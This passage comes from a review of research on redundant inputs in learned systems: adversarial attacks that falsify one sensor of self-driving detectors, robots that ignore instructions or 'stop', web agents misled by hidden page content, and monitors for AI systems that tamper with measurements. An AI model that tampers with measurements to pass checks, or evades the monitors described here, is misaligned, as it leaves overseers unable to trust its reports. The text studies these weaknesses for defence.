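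Security therefore depends on how many separate things an attacker must control, which can be much smaller than the number of channels. A browser agent that compares the screenshot with the page code could detect an attacker who has altered only the code sent to the agent. The comparison does not protect against the website's owner, who controls both.

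## Experiments that falsify one sensor of a fused system

The calculations for averaging and voting apply when someone knows the rule that combines the sensors. A trained network learns its own rule, so researchers have to falsify one input and measure how much worse the network performs. Much of the evidence comes from object detectors in self-driving cars, which find cars, pedestrians and cyclists with cameras and *LiDAR*, a laser scanner that measures distances.

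### Two early results that seem to disagree

In *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Sensor Fusion Models* (2020), Wang, Wu and colleagues found that a detector with two sensors usually withstood an attack on one of them better than a detector with only the attacked sensor. They trained four versions of one network, YOLOv4: one on camera images, one on LiDAR, one that joined both at the input (early fusion) and one that joined them near the output (late fusion). They scored each by mean average precision (mAP), which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a detector finds more of the objects with fewer false alarms. On 202 street scenes without an attack, early fusion scored 0.361, late fusion 0.350, the camera alone 0.322 and LiDAR alone 0.238.

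The attacks were *worst-case perturbations*, small changes to an input calculated to cause as much error as possible. The researchers altered either the colours in the camera image or the positions of the LiDAR points, and left the other sensor's data unchanged. Fusion helped most in two situations. Early fusion did much better than the camera-only network when the changes could cover the whole image, and both fused networks did far better than the LiDAR-only network when the LiDAR points were altered.

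*Defending Multimodal Fusion Models against Single-Source Adversaries* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2022) reports a much worse result. Each of its three tasks used three channels, so two unaltered channels always outnumbered the falsified one. The table shows the results for networks that extract features from each channel and then join them. The last column gives the score of a network that never had the attacked channel.

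| Task and score | False channel | No attack | Under attack | Trained without that channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding cars (average precision, %) | Camera image | 93.5 | 14.3 | 90.4 |
| | Depth from LiDAR | 93.5 | 1.6 | 93.2 |
| | Depth from stereo cameras | 93.5 | 3.6 | 92.8 |
| Naming the verb for a kitchen action (accuracy, %) | Video frames | 59.0 | 0.1 | 55.8 |
| | Motion | 59.0 | 0.2 | 50.0 |
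| | Sound | 59.0 | 0.1 | 53.9 |
| Telling positive film reviews from negative ones (accuracy, %) | Sound | 79.8 | 56.9 | 78.6 |
| | Video | 79.8 | 51.2 | 73.4 |
| | Text | 79.8 | 39.5 | 69.8 |

Each channel was almost redundant for finding cars, given the other two. Leaving the LiDAR out of training reduced performance by 0.3 points, but falsifying it reduced performance by 92.

Yang and colleagues also trained a separate network on each channel and averaged the results, but a single false channel still cut the precision for cars from 93.6% to between 3% and 13%. The attack could change each pixel only slightly, but slight changes to the input can change a network's output greatly. If the two networks with unaltered inputs each give "car" a score of +5 and the attacked one gives it −20, the average is −3.3 and the system misses the car.

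Falsifying any one of the three channels broke the car detector, so each channel must have influenced its output, and the detector can't have relied on only one. But the results don't show how much it normally relied on each, because the last column comes from newly trained networks rather than the attacked detector. To tell whether the most damaging channel to falsify was also the one the detector relied on most, we would need a test that hid or swapped channels in the attacked detector.

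### Why the results differ

Part of the disagreement is real, because both groups compared fused networks with single-channel networks under the same attack and got different results. Wang and colleagues found that the fused networks usually held up better, while Yang and colleagues found them not significantly better at detecting objects or recognising kitchen actions. Yang and colleagues also applied a stricter standard by measuring how close a fused network came to the score that its unfalsified channels would allow. If an attack cut a fused detector's score from 0.36 to 0.10 and a camera-only detector's from 0.32 to 0.02, fusion would look helpful by the first comparison and inadequate by the stricter standard.

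In the car task, Yang and colleagues let the attacker change each pixel by up to 16 of 256 brightness levels. Wang and colleagues tried a range of attack strengths and report that all their models did very badly when an attacker could make large changes anywhere in the image. So the two results agree for strong attacks.

The form of the LiDAR data may matter as much. Wang and colleagues moved the laser points in space and then converted them into a depth image, which smoothed out part of the change. Yang and colleagues altered the depth image directly. Wang and colleagues also tested AVOD, another fused detector, which uses a map of the points seen from above that preserves every displacement. They found it very vulnerable through both sensors, and more so through LiDAR. This result is much closer to what Yang and colleagues found, so the YOLOv4 results don't show that fusion protects detectors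 in general.

Wang and colleagues trained the YOLOv4 networks for their main tests from scratch, because pretraining on images might have led the networks to ignore the LiDAR. This makes the comparison fairer, but the results may not carry over to agents built on pretrained image models, such as VLAs.

The precaution also doesn't show how much the trained networks used each sensor. Late fusion had a large advantage when the LiDAR was false, but it did substantially worse than early fusion when the whole image was false. A network that relied mainly on its camera would produce the same pattern, since false LiDAR would hardly affect it. It would seem robust because it neglected the LiDAR, not because it checked one sensor against the other.

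The same question arises when researchers train a detector to resist attacks on one sensor. Wang and colleagues retrained the early-fusion detector on falsified images, a method called *adversarial training*. Its score on unaltered data fell from 0.361 to 0.200, and it became less robust to LiDAR attacks and to all but very strong image attacks. A shift of reliance from the camera to the LiDAR could explain why LiDAR attacks did more damage, but not why image attacks did too. Wang and colleagues think the network overfitted to the attack and became too cautious. They show an example in which a late-fusion detector, retrained in the same way, drew far too large a box around a car. Measuring the detector's reliance on each sensor before and after retraining could show whether a shift also occurred.

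### Attacks through the less important sensor

*Fusion Is Not Enough* (Cheng, Choi and colleagues, 2023) tested whether false camera images do little harm when a detector relies mostly on its LiDAR. The experiments used six detectors that combine LiDAR with cameras facing in all directions, and falsified only the camera images.

They first established that the camera was the less important sensor. Versions of the detectors trained only on LiDAR did almost as well as the fused ones, while camera-only versions did much worse. They also added random noise to one sensor at a time in fused detectors, and noise in the LiDAR lowered performance considerably more than noise in the cameras. Only the noise test measures how much the fused detectors themselves rely on each sensor.

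Cheng and colleagues then searched for the parts of the image where false content would do the most damage. In four detectors, these were mainly the objects themselves. In the other two, both called BEVFusion but developed by different groups, almost any part of the scene was vulnerable, including empty road. They therefore ran two tests. In one, a printed pattern covered about a ninth of the back of a vehicle, and they recorded the detector's confidence that the vehicle was there. In the other, the pattern lay on the road, and they measured mAP for all objects in the scene.

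The "LiDAR only" and "Both sensors" columns give mAP on a standard benchmark without an attack. The other columns come from individual driving scenes, so their mAP values are higher.

| Detector | LiDAR only | Both sensors | Confidence in target, before and after | Scene mAP, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFusion-PKU | 0.649 | 0.679 | 0.712 → 0.168 | 0.824 → 0.353 |
| BEVFusion-MIT | 0.576 | 0.664 | 0.714 → 0.219 | 0.886 → 0.553 |
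| TransFusion | 0.655 | 0.689 | 0.655 → 0.070 | 0.758 → 0.759 |
| DeepInteraction | 0.692 | 0.699 | 0.658 → 0.110 | 0.807 → 0.808 |
| UVTR | 0.609 | 0.654 | 0.894 → 0.189 | 0.850 → 0.862 |
| PointAugmenting | – | – | 0.734 → 0.177 | 0.724 → 0.716 |

On average, a pattern on the vehicle cut the fused detectors' confidence from 0.728 to 0.156. Every detector's average fell below 0.3, the minimum for a detection to count, even though the LiDAR showed the vehicle correctly throughout. A camera-only detector lost 90% of its confidence under the same kind of attack, while the fused detectors lost between 69% and 89%, so the accurate LiDAR data gave only modest protection. Detection of other objects hardly changed.

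How much a detector gained from its cameras was a poor guide to how much harm false images could do. DeepInteraction gained only 0.007 mAP from its cameras, yet false camera images cut its confidence in the target by 83%. BEVFusion-MIT gained the most from its cameras, 0.088 mAP, and lost the least confidence. Five detectors are too few to establish a trend, but there is no sign in these results that false images do less harm when the cameras are less useful.

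An input that normally has little effect on a fused system can still dominate its output when falsified. Suppose a detector adds 0.9 times a LiDAR feature to 0.1 times a camera feature, and both features normally lie between −1 and 1. Replacing one ordinary camera image with another can change the sum by at most 0.2. But if a printed pattern drives the camera feature to −20, the camera contributes −2, which outweighs even the strongest normal LiDAR contribution of 0.9. The detector's everyday reliance on a feature depends on its weight and usual range, but an attacker can exceed that range, so vulnerability depends on the weight and the most extreme value the attacker can produce.

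A detector that relies little on a sensor in normal use can still be vulnerable to attacks on that sensor. A detector that has learned to rely on its LiDAR would be immune to camera attacks only if it ignored the camera completely, and training often leaves a small reliance on the camera. A swap test with ordinary images could miss that reliance, because it never pushes the camera input outside its normal range.

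A failed attack on one sensor does not prove that a detector ignores that sensor. A pattern on the road had almost no effect on four of the detectors, but the pattern on the vehicle did affect them, which shows that they used their cameras. Cheng and colleagues trace the difference between detectors to the part of the network that processes images. The two BEVFusion detectors used a transformer, which combines information from distant parts of an image, while most of the others used a convolutional network, which works on small neighbourhoods. When the researchers retrained BEVFusion-MIT with a convolutional network, its sensitive areas became more concentrated on objects. So where a detector is vulnerable can depend on how it processes data from one sensor, as well as on how it combines data from all of them.

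The exact percentages may not hold elsewhere. The road test used 245 frames from a single scene, in which the car was waiting at a traffic light, and the vehicle test followed one target in another scene. The attacker also had complete knowledge of the detector. Cheng and colleagues did test a printed pattern. They photographed three people on a closed road, with and without the pattern on the ground, and replaced the dataset's front-camera images with the photographs. With the pattern, BEVFusion-PKU's average confidence score for the pedestrians fell from 0.672 to 0.217. They did not test a moving car, so the experiment doesn't show how often a missed detection would lead to a collision.

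### From a false reading to a wrong manoeuvre

A car doesn't brake or steer on the basis of one detection. Its software usually tracks objects over time, predicts their movements and then plans a path, and an error can disappear at any of these stages. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge", a type of review common in security research), selected 121 papers on attacks and defences for cars, ground robots and drones. They worked out what would have to be true for each type of attack to affect the vehicle's movements. These are some of their conditions:

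| False input | Condition for it to get through |
|---|---|
| Satellite position | Satellite data dominate the position estimate |
| LiDAR points that add or hide an object | LiDAR dominates object detection |
| Pattern that adds or hides an object in the camera image | The vehicle detects objects by camera alone |
| Radar signal that adds or hides an object | The vehicle detects objects by radar alone |
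| Disturbed motion sensor | The motion sensor dominates the combined estimate |
| Altered traffic sign | The vehicle has no map that lists the sign, and the situation makes the error matter |

Most of these conditions concern reliance, but few experiments tested whether they hold. Of 59 attacks on detection or localisation, researchers had tested only four on a system that combined sensors. An attack's success rate against a camera-only detector is weak evidence of how well it would work on a car that also has LiDAR. The attack may still work, since Cheng and colleagues hid objects from six detectors that used both sensors. Their result suggests that the condition for camera patterns is too strict, at least when the attacker knows the network.

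One sensor can also dominate because engineers designed the system that way. Baidu's Apollo, an open driving system, processes each sensor's data separately and then combines the results. Earlier attacks on Apollo succeeded through LiDAR alone, which Cheng and colleagues attribute to the higher weight Apollo gives LiDAR results. That weight can be looked up, whereas in a network that merges features, one has to measure each sensor's influence.

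Zhang and colleagues found that the distance and duration of an error often decide whether it matters. A phantom car has to appear close ahead to cause hard braking, but close objects produce dense LiDAR data that are difficult to imitate. According to the review, phantoms within 5 m are hard to produce on newer sensors. A phantom farther away may be more practical if it moves convincingly, because the prediction software may then predict that it will cross the car's path. An attack that hides a real object has to work consistently, since tracking software tolerates a few missed detections. Apollo also smooths the paths of objects and may not predict any movement for those that are nearly still, which could stop some attacks that work on simpler test systems.

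An attack causes harm most directly when it makes the car detect a nonexistent object in the road, miss a real one, or misjudge its own position and drive off the road. Errors such as a misread sign or a wrongly predicted turn cause harm only in particular situations. Experts made these judgements by reasoning through each attack, not by road tests.

Zhang and colleagues tried three attacks on recorded driving data. In one, they delayed the LiDAR by a second and left the camera images current. The fused detector, a version of BEVFusion, then misplaced some objects and missed a vehicle 10 m ahead. Every LiDAR reading was genuine but out of date, like the old page code that misled the web agents. The current camera images did not correct the error, which suggests that the detector relied mainly on LiDAR in that case. One example can't show how often this happens, and comparing the two sensors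 would require the opposite test, with delayed images and current LiDAR.

*SoK* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026), a second review, covers 48 studies of attacks on how cars perceive their surroundings. Only seven dealt with systems that combine sensors, and only 15 included real-world tests. Researchers who defeat a single sensor often recommend adding another as a defence, but Khan and colleagues point out that these researchers often give no evidence that the combined system would resist the attack. The results of Yang and Cheng and their colleagues show why that evidence is needed.

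### When both sensors agree on a falsehood

Even a system that compares its sensors perfectly can't detect false data that is consistent across all of them. Khan and Hasan (2026), in *Cross-Modal Phantom*, simulated this by adding non-existent cars and pedestrians to 400 recorded street scenes. They inserted each phantom into the camera image and the LiDAR data at matching positions, 20 to 40 m ahead of the car carrying the sensors. The detector accepted 176 of 200 cars and 166 of 200 pedestrians, or 85.5% overall. They counted a phantom as accepted if the detector put an object of the right type in the right place with a confidence above 0.5.

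Cross-checking is limited here even in principle, because both of the car's sensors are falsified and no accurate reading remains to compare them with. Adding an accurate radar would let the car detect a conflict, but a majority vote would still favour the phantom. The 14.5% of phantoms that failed don't necessarily show that cross-checking worked, because detectors also miss some real cars and pedestrians.

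The 85.5% figure does not by itself show that falsifying the camera data was necessary. The detector was built around PointPillars, which Khan and colleagues' review lists among methods for finding objects in LiDAR data. One of Khan and Hasan's illustrations shows the detector accepting a phantom pedestrian after a LiDAR injection. If the detector largely ignored its camera, false LiDAR data alone might have worked almost as often. An experiment could test this by comparing phantoms placed in both sensors, in the LiDAR only and in the camera only. A much lower success rate in the last two conditions would show that the detector required agreement between the sensors. If the LiDAR-only rate were also about 85%, that would show that the detector relies on one sensor, and the original result would be weak evidence about coordinated attacks.

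Coordinated falsification is also harder outside a simulation. Khan and Hasan edited the recorded data rather than deceiving real sensors. Khan and colleagues note that sunlight, filters in the camera and small timing errors could all spoil a real attempt. A system that truly requires two sensors to agree is therefore still harder to attack, even though it can't rule out a phantom.

### Satellite positions and two kinds of dependence

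Satellite-position spoofing is a useful comparison because many of the systems it affects never learned to depend on the signal. In the aircraft that OPSGROUP described, engineers had connected several systems to GPS, so a wiring diagram would reveal the dependence. Such incidents are not evidence that training leads an agent to neglect its other channels.

Self-driving cars usually combine data from satellites, motion sensors, LiDAR and cameras. Zhang and colleagues say this reduces the effect of spoofing, and that attackers can often control the false position only to within metres. But they describe an attack that made a car's position estimate drift far enough to take it off the road, despite the other sensors. The attack exploited moments when the satellite data could override more reliable sources.

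Such moments arise because a Kalman filter, in the simplest case, weighs its inputs by the same formula as the best average of two noisy sensors, so the satellite reading counts for more when the other sensors are less certain. If satellite readings have a standard deviation of 1 m and matching the LiDAR to the map gives the car's position to within 0.2 m, the satellite reading gets a weight of about 4%. A false reading that is 5 m off then moves the estimate by only 19 cm. If the car enters a place where the LiDAR finds few landmarks and the uncertainty in its position grows to 2 m, the weight rises to 80%, and the same false reading moves the estimate by 4 m, about the width of a lane.

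A filter that gives satellite data a weight of 4% nearly all the time could therefore still be vulnerable at a few points on a route, which an average measure of reliance would miss. Because engineers wrote the formula for the weight, they can calculate it at every moment and either limit it or slow the car down when it gets too high.

A learned navigation policy has no such formula to inspect. Zhang and colleagues exclude systems that learn to go directly from sensor data to driving, so we can't infer from their conditions how one would respond to a false position. The robot arm that Zhao and colleagues trained gives some indication, because it followed false hand-height readings. Those readings guided the hand to the right place, but others might have guided it to the wrong place just as well.

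A drone trained with a camera and a satellite position that is always accurate could develop the same habit, since a position is easier to decode than an image. To test this, an experimenter could shift only the reported position by 1, 5 and then 20 m, and record how far the drone's path moves each time. Repeating the test in fog and over featureless ground would show whether the drone, like the Kalman filter, relies more on the satellite signal when its camera provides less information.

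## When the ignored input is the human instruction

Training can make a spoken or typed instruction redundant, just as it can make a second camera redundant. If every instruction matches what the scene already suggests, a robot can complete all its training tasks without using the instructions. But people use instructions to choose, correct and stop what a robot does, so a robot that has learned to ignore them is hard to supervise.

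### How a scene gives away its command

Researchers often collect demonstrations by having someone repeat one task many times in one place. A scene with a cabinet then nearly always comes with the instruction to open it. Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LangForce*, give an upper limit on how much an instruction can matter in such data. Let v be the camera images, ℓ the instruction and a the demonstrator's action. The information that the instruction and the action share, once the scene is known, is

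$$I(\ell;a\mid v)=H(\ell\mid v)-H(\ell\mid v,a)\le H(\ell\mid v).$$

H(ℓ|v) is the uncertainty about the instruction for someone who sees only the scene. Subtracting H(ℓ|v,a) can't raise it, because uncertainty is never negative.

If a scene has only one possible task, H(ℓ|v) = −log₂ 1 = 0 bits, and the instruction adds no information. With four equally likely tasks, H(ℓ|v) = −4 × ¼ × log₂ ¼ = 2 bits, and a policy that ignores the instruction picks the right task only a quarter of the time.

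The instruction may convey less than this limit. If two of the four instructions call for the same movement, seeing that movement leaves one bit of uncertainty about which of them the person gave. The person gives one of those two instructions half the time, so H(ℓ|v,a) is 0.5 bits and the instruction and action share 1.5 bits. Uneven data lower the limit itself. If a scene comes with one task 97% of the time and with each of three others 1% of the time, H(ℓ|v) is only 0.24 bits, and a policy that always does the common task is right 97% of the time.

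Lian and colleagues tested how well policies perform when trained without any instructions. They used LIBERO, a simulation benchmark with four suites of ten tasks each. The second column of the table is based on *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (2026), which used the task files to work out what each scene leaves unspecified about the task.

| Suite | What the scene leaves open | Success, trained with instructions | Success, trained without |
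|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Object | Nothing: one task per scene | 98.8% | 99.6% |
| LIBERO-Long | Usually nothing | 92.0% | 86.0% |
| LIBERO-Spatial | Which of two identical bowls to move | 97.8% | 90.2% |
| LIBERO-Goal | Which of ten tasks to do | 97.4% | 9.8% |

In LIBERO-Goal, the instruction carries up to 3.3 bits of information, and without it the policy did about as well as if it had picked one of the ten tasks at random. More surprisingly, in LIBERO-Spatial the policy trained without instructions succeeded far more than half the time, even though a person would need the instruction to choose between two identical bowls. The arrangement of the objects must have indicated which bowl to move, so a network can find a redundancy that a task's designers did not intend.

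*Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) points to another imbalance, which is that a demonstration contains hundreds of image-action pairs but only one instruction, so language varies much less than the other data. Policies trained on LIBERO-Goal, which has the same imbalance, do use their instructions, so the imbalance alone doesn't make an instruction redundant. It may matter more for mid-task corrections, since the policy never sees an instruction change partway through a task during training.

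### Five models with an empty prompt

*Not All Features Are Created Equal* (Grant, Zhao and Wang, 2026) provides the broadest evidence on how VLAs use instructions. It covers five models (π0.5, OpenVLA-OFT, X-VLA, GR00T N1.5 and SmolVLA) and a control policy without language, in more than 420,000 task attempts, nearly all in simulation. The table shows each model's success rate with the correct instruction and with an empty one.

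| Model | Goal | Spatial | Long | Object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 92.6% → 5.8% | 91.0% → 55.0% | 86.4% → 56.6% | 91.0% → 31.6% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 98.0% → 12.0% | 92.0% → 58.0% | – | 100.0% → 96.0% |
| X-VLA | 94.0% → 10.0% | 98.0% → 48.0% | 87.6% → 28.0% | 100.0% → 60.0% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 97.0% → 0.0% | – | 83.0% → 67.0% | 93.0% → 70.0% |
| SmolVLA | – | – | – | 89.2% → 0.0% |

Without an instruction, the first four models all scored at least five times higher on LIBERO-Object, where the scene determines the task, than on LIBERO-Goal, where it doesn't. The bound predicts this pattern. OpenVLA-OFT on LIBERO-Object is the clearest case of collapse, since removing the instruction lowered its score by only 4 points.

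SmolVLA, the exception, failed in all 500 attempts on LIBERO-Object with an empty prompt. In a smaller test, it succeeded in 11 of 12 attempts with the true instruction and in none with an empty, one-token or irrelevant prompt. But a version trained on MetaWorld, another simulation benchmark, succeeded in 82.0% of attempts at easy tasks without an instruction and 85.0% with one. SmolVLA's dependence on language therefore comes from how it was trained for a particular benchmark, not from its architecture alone.

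SmolVLA also shows a limit of the bound. Lian and colleagues argue that when the scene determines the instruction, a model cannot learn to depend on the instruction beyond what the scene already provides. But SmolVLA needed an instruction that added 0 bits of information to the scene. The bound shows that training doesn't reward using such an instruction, but a network may come to depend on it anyway, which is entanglement rather than collapse.

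A model can also need an instruction without following it. π0.5's success rate on LIBERO-Object fell by more than half when the prompt was empty, but in 220 attempts, changing the object's name in the instruction made no detectable difference to where its hand ended up. Grant and colleagues conclude that π0.5 needs an object name to begin the task but doesn't use it to decide where to go.

They also told π0.5 *not* to do a task. It completed the task in 96.7% of 30 trials, compared with 86.7% under the normal instruction in the same run. The gap is only three trials, so it may be chance. But the 95% interval for the 96.7% figure starts at about 83%, so the words "do not" clearly failed to stop the robot. The test can't distinguish a policy that ignores the whole sentence from one that recognises the task but misses the negation.

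The networks still contained information about the prompt. Grant and colleagues report that linear probes identified the type of prompt (such as correct, empty or negated) with over 99% accuracy in every model that takes language, although their detailed results give this figure only for π0.5, at 99.3%. A model might not use the information that a probe can decode, and recognising the type of prompt is easier than understanding it, because an empty prompt differs from a full sentence in obvious ways.

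A further experiment gives better evidence that the language pathway works. On LIBERO-Goal, the researchers replaced the instruction with meaningless filler and edited one layer of π0.5 to restore the signal that the true instruction normally produces. π0.5 then completed the chosen task in 113 of 150 attempts, compared with 6 of 150 after a random edit of the same size. Similar edits worked on X-VLA and GR00T, and on SmolVLA in LIBERO-Object, but not on OpenVLA-OFT. So the models that responded to the edits can act on a goal from language, at least for tasks they already know, and an inability to read instructions doesn't fully explain why they ignore them elsewhere.

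### When the words and the picture disagree

A more direct test of obedience is to change the instruction while keeping the scene the same, and *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* reports this test for OpenVLA-OFT. On LIBERO-Object, when the instruction named another object in view, the robot did the scene's usual task in 97% to 100% of attempts and the instructed one in at most 1%. On LIBERO-Goal, it completed the new task 97% of the time. The same architecture therefore follows or ignores a person's instruction depending on whether the scene alone was enough to determine the task during training.

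Failure to do a new task is weaker evidence that a model ignores its instruction. *APT* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenVLA and π0 scored 0% when the instruction named a different object in a familiar scene. But both also scored 0% when the instruction stayed the same and the objects changed places, so they may have been unable to cope with any change. The results for π0.5 are more informative because it succeeded in 8% to 38% of attempts after the objects moved, depending on the suite, but in at most 1% after the instruction changed.

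In *LA4VLA*, Lin, Du and colleagues (2026) ran the opposite test, keeping the instruction fixed and changing the picture. They used a small policy trained on short movements with a stated direction, such as lowering an object towards a target. The table gives the results for 100 cases per condition. Picking a direction at random would score 50% in the middle column.

| Picture | Moves in the instructed direction | Similarity to the demonstrated movement (−1 to 1) |
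|---|---|---|
| The one that belongs to the instruction | 98% | 0.95 |
| None | 63% | 0.16 |
| Another from the same scene | 66% | 0.37 |
| One from a movement in the opposite direction | 35% | 0.03 |

The instruction "Lower the object" is enough to choose between up and down, but without the picture the robot did only a little better than chance. A missing picture was unfamiliar to the policy, and that alone may have disrupted it. That explains the last row less well, because the picture there was an ordinary one from the robot's own data, and the policy moved against its instruction in 65% of cases. It would probably have done so almost every time if it had followed only the picture, so the words still had some influence. The test covers only one policy, and the test's designers were proposing a training method to correct this weakness.

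### The instruction may choose the task but not whether to start

A robot can follow instructions well and still act when it has none. Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act*, tested six trained policies on LIBERO-Goal, where the instruction matters most. They gave each policy an empty instruction from 200 starting positions. All six moved in every attempt, and five completed one of the ten tasks in 30.5% to 94.0% of attempts, depending on the policy.

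With an empty prompt, the π0.5 policy in this study completed the intended task only 9.0% of the time but completed some task 94.0% of the time. A robot that fails the intended task may have held still, tried and failed, or done something else, so a low success rate without an instruction doesn't show that the robot waits.

Two of the policies, both versions of GR00T N1.7, followed a different instruction for the same scene 92% and 96% of the time. But when given an impossible instruction, such as "eat the cream cheese", they still completed some task in 61% and 73% of attempts. Adding the sentence "if no task is given do not move" did not keep any of the six policies still, and in three of them it increased the number of unrequested tasks.

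The training data explain this. Each demonstration starts with an instruction and ends when the task is done, and some researchers also delete the moments when the robot stands still. As Jang and colleagues point out, the data therefore contain no example of a robot being asked to hold still. The bound also works with the action in place of the instruction. Let m be the choice between moving and holding still. Then

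$$I(\ell;m\mid v)\le H(m\mid v).$$

If the robot moves in every training example, H(m|v) is zero, so the instruction carries no information about whether to move. It can still carry 3.3 bits about which task to do.

### Stopping or correcting a task under way

A command can also become redundant during a task. Suppose a scene allows four equally likely tasks and only one involves a wine bottle. Before the robot moves, the instruction provides 2 bits of information about the task. Once the robot's hand has closed around the bottle, the images show which task it is doing, so the instruction adds 0 bits. From that point in the task, every training example rewards the robot for finishing the task it has started, whether or not it uses the instruction.

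This suggests, but does not establish, that such a robot may not respond to a spoken "stop". The word may never occur in ordinary demonstrations, in which case the robot could not have learned it. If the person recording the demonstrations said "stop" only when the task was visibly finished, the word was redundant. In both cases, the robot has no training example in which "stop" was the only reason to stop.

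*Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely* (Liu, Wang et al., 2026) provides related evidence from policies trained to avoid a prohibited task. In its tests, an ordinary policy began the task and then handed over control to a retrained one. Some of the retrained policies did not turn on a stove when they controlled the robot from the start, but turned it on in nearly all attempts after an early handover and in all attempts after a handover midway. Across three LIBERO suites, policies retrained by one method completed 50.6% of the prohibited tasks after a handover. These results show that a partly completed task can lead a policy to continue when it would not have begun. They don't show how policies respond to spoken commands, because the prohibition was built in by training.

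Preventing a robot from completing a prohibited task isn't always enough, either. Under some of the policies, the robot left the task unfinished but dropped the bottle it was holding. A robot that stops for a person therefore also needs to have learned to stop safely.

Corrections seem to work poorly too. In *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) collected failed attempts and had another AI model write a short correction for each, such as where to grasp the object. They then repeated each attempt with the correction added to the instruction. For comparison, they tried reversed corrections, which gave the opposite advice, and simple retries with a new random seed.

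| Models | Failed attempts | Succeed on retry | Succeed with correction | Succeed with reversed correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three general VLAs | 390 | 28.2% | 12.8% | 11.8% |
| Two VLAs designed to follow instructions better | 294 | 11.2% | 6.8% | 3.4% |

The retries had an advantage because they used new random numbers, while the corrected attempts reused the ones that had led to failure. Comparing the corrections with their opposites is fairer, because both used the same random numbers. None of the five models did significantly better with the corrections than with their opposites. Some corrections were mistaken (in a manual check, 44 of 50 matched the actual failure), and success is an indirect measure because a robot can follow a correction and still fail. But when the researchers looked at movements instead, the models went in the direction the correction specified about 53%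 of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance.

Park and colleagues suspect this happens because each whole demonstration has only one instruction, and training with more detailed instructions did make the robots' movements more responsive. This fits the calculation for the wine bottle. A robot trained with one instruction per demonstration can learn that words identify a task without learning that they can change how it does the task.

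None of this affects an emergency stop that cuts power to the motors, because that signal doesn't pass through the learned policy. The risk arises when people expect to direct a robot by talking to it, or treat a spoken command as a substitute for a separate stop.

### Why acceptance tests miss the problem

Before putting a robot into service, a buyer might test it on a few hundred tasks and require 95% success. On LIBERO-Object, the policy that Lian and colleagues trained without instructions would pass with 99.6%, slightly ahead of the normal policy's 98.8%. More trials of the same kind wouldn't reveal that the robot ignores instructions, because each instruction asks for what it would have done anyway.

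Even deliberately corrupting the instruction can mislead a tester who looks only at success. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) describes a policy that made nearly the same movements when a string of random letters replaced "pick up the salad dressing." Such a tester could mistake this for robustness to typing errors.

A short test with conflicting instructions would be much more informative. The LIBERO-Object results suggest that OpenVLA-OFT would obey at most one or two of 20 instructions that named a different visible object. The tester should also record which task the robot did, and include trials in which the correct response is to do nothing. These recommendations are inferences, since the evidence comes from simulation and a commercial robot's training data may be more varied.

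### When a person and an agent watch different things

Supervision can also fail when the agent uses its instructions, if the supervisor watches a channel that the agent ignores. A web agent's supervisor usually looks at the screen, while the agent may act on the page code. Suppose the code contains an old share price and the screen shows the current one. The agent proposes a sale based on the old price, and the supervisor approves it after checking the price on the screen, which the agent didn't use.

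Li, Geng and colleagues (2026) showed in *When Agents See Differently* that app content people rarely notice can misdirect phone agents. On average, it did so in 67.2% of tests in working apps. They describe this as a gap between the interface a user sees and the one an agent observes. Their study tested deliberate deception, but the share price example requires no attacker.

The same gap could arise with a robot. An operator may see a clear path in the video from its head camera while the robot acts on a wrist camera that something has blocked. If the records contain only the head camera's video, they could also mislead a later investigation. A sensible precaution is to show and record the input the agent relies on, but someone has to measure that reliance first, and it may change between situations.

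### Monitors that receive several measurements

People increasingly use learned monitors to check other AI systems, and these monitors can have redundant inputs too. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023) concerns AI systems that manipulate the measurements used to judge their work, so that bad results look good. It names two clues a detector could use: genuine measurements have consistent relationships with one another, and failed attempts at tampering may leave evidence.

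A monitor can use those clues only if it uses several measurements. Suppose a warehouse has a camera, a scale and a tag reader that each show whether a package is on its shelf. An agent has lost the package and tries to falsify all three, with a 90% chance of success on each, independently. A monitor that compares the measurements has a chance to notice whenever at least one attempt fails:

$$1-0.9^3=0.271.$$

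The comparing monitor notices 27% of the time. A monitor that has come to rely only on the camera notices only when the attempt to spoof the camera fails, which is 10% of the time. With ten independent measurements, the comparing monitor's chance of noticing rises to 65%, while the camera-only monitor's stays at 10%.

Collapse is plausible here because the three measurements nearly always agree in honest data. This is an inference from the theory and from other networks, since none of the collapse experiments tested a tampering monitor. It suggests that a monitor's training or testing data should include cases where some measurements are false and others true. Training only on successful, complete tampering wouldn't provide such cases, because all the measurements would again agree.

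### Redundancy in the EU AI Act

Under Article 15 of the EU AI Act, the robustness of high-risk AI systems "may be achieved through technical redundancy solutions", such as backup or fail-safe plans. As adopted in 2024, the Act set its high-risk requirements to apply from August 2026 for most systems and from August 2027 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest.

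The word "may" in the article permits redundancy as a method without declaring it sufficient. The article relies on an engineering tradition, described in *A Roadmap Towards Resilient Internet of Things for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2018), in which a majority vote among three copies of a component hides a single fault. Engineers build the vote into those systems, but a neural network with three cameras has no such vote unless someone adds one or training happens to produce an equivalent.

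A manufacturer could therefore list two cameras as technical redundancy even though the robot would fail if it lost one of them. A backup controller that takes over when the main one fails doesn't have this weakness, as long as the signal that triggers it is independent of the learned policy. For redundancy inside a network, the relevant evidence would be tests that remove or falsify each input in turn. Article 15 also calls for measures against inputs designed to make a model err, which is another reason to include false inputs in the tests.

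Article 14, on human oversight, calls for a stop button or a similar procedure that halts a system in a safe state. The policies that dropped the bottle would have trouble meeting that standard even though they left the prohibited task unfinished. These articles cover only systems that the Act classes as high-risk, so whether they apply to a particular robot or software agent depends on its use.

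### When relying on one source helps

Reliance on one source can also make an agent easier to supervise. An auditor has to check eight combinations if a decision depends on three yes-or-no inputs, but only two cases if it depends on one. A supervisor also has only one source to protect and display, and an agent that ignores a channel can't be misled through it. For example, a warehouse robot that takes commands only from a secure console is safer in one respect than a robot that also obeys anyone who speaks near it.

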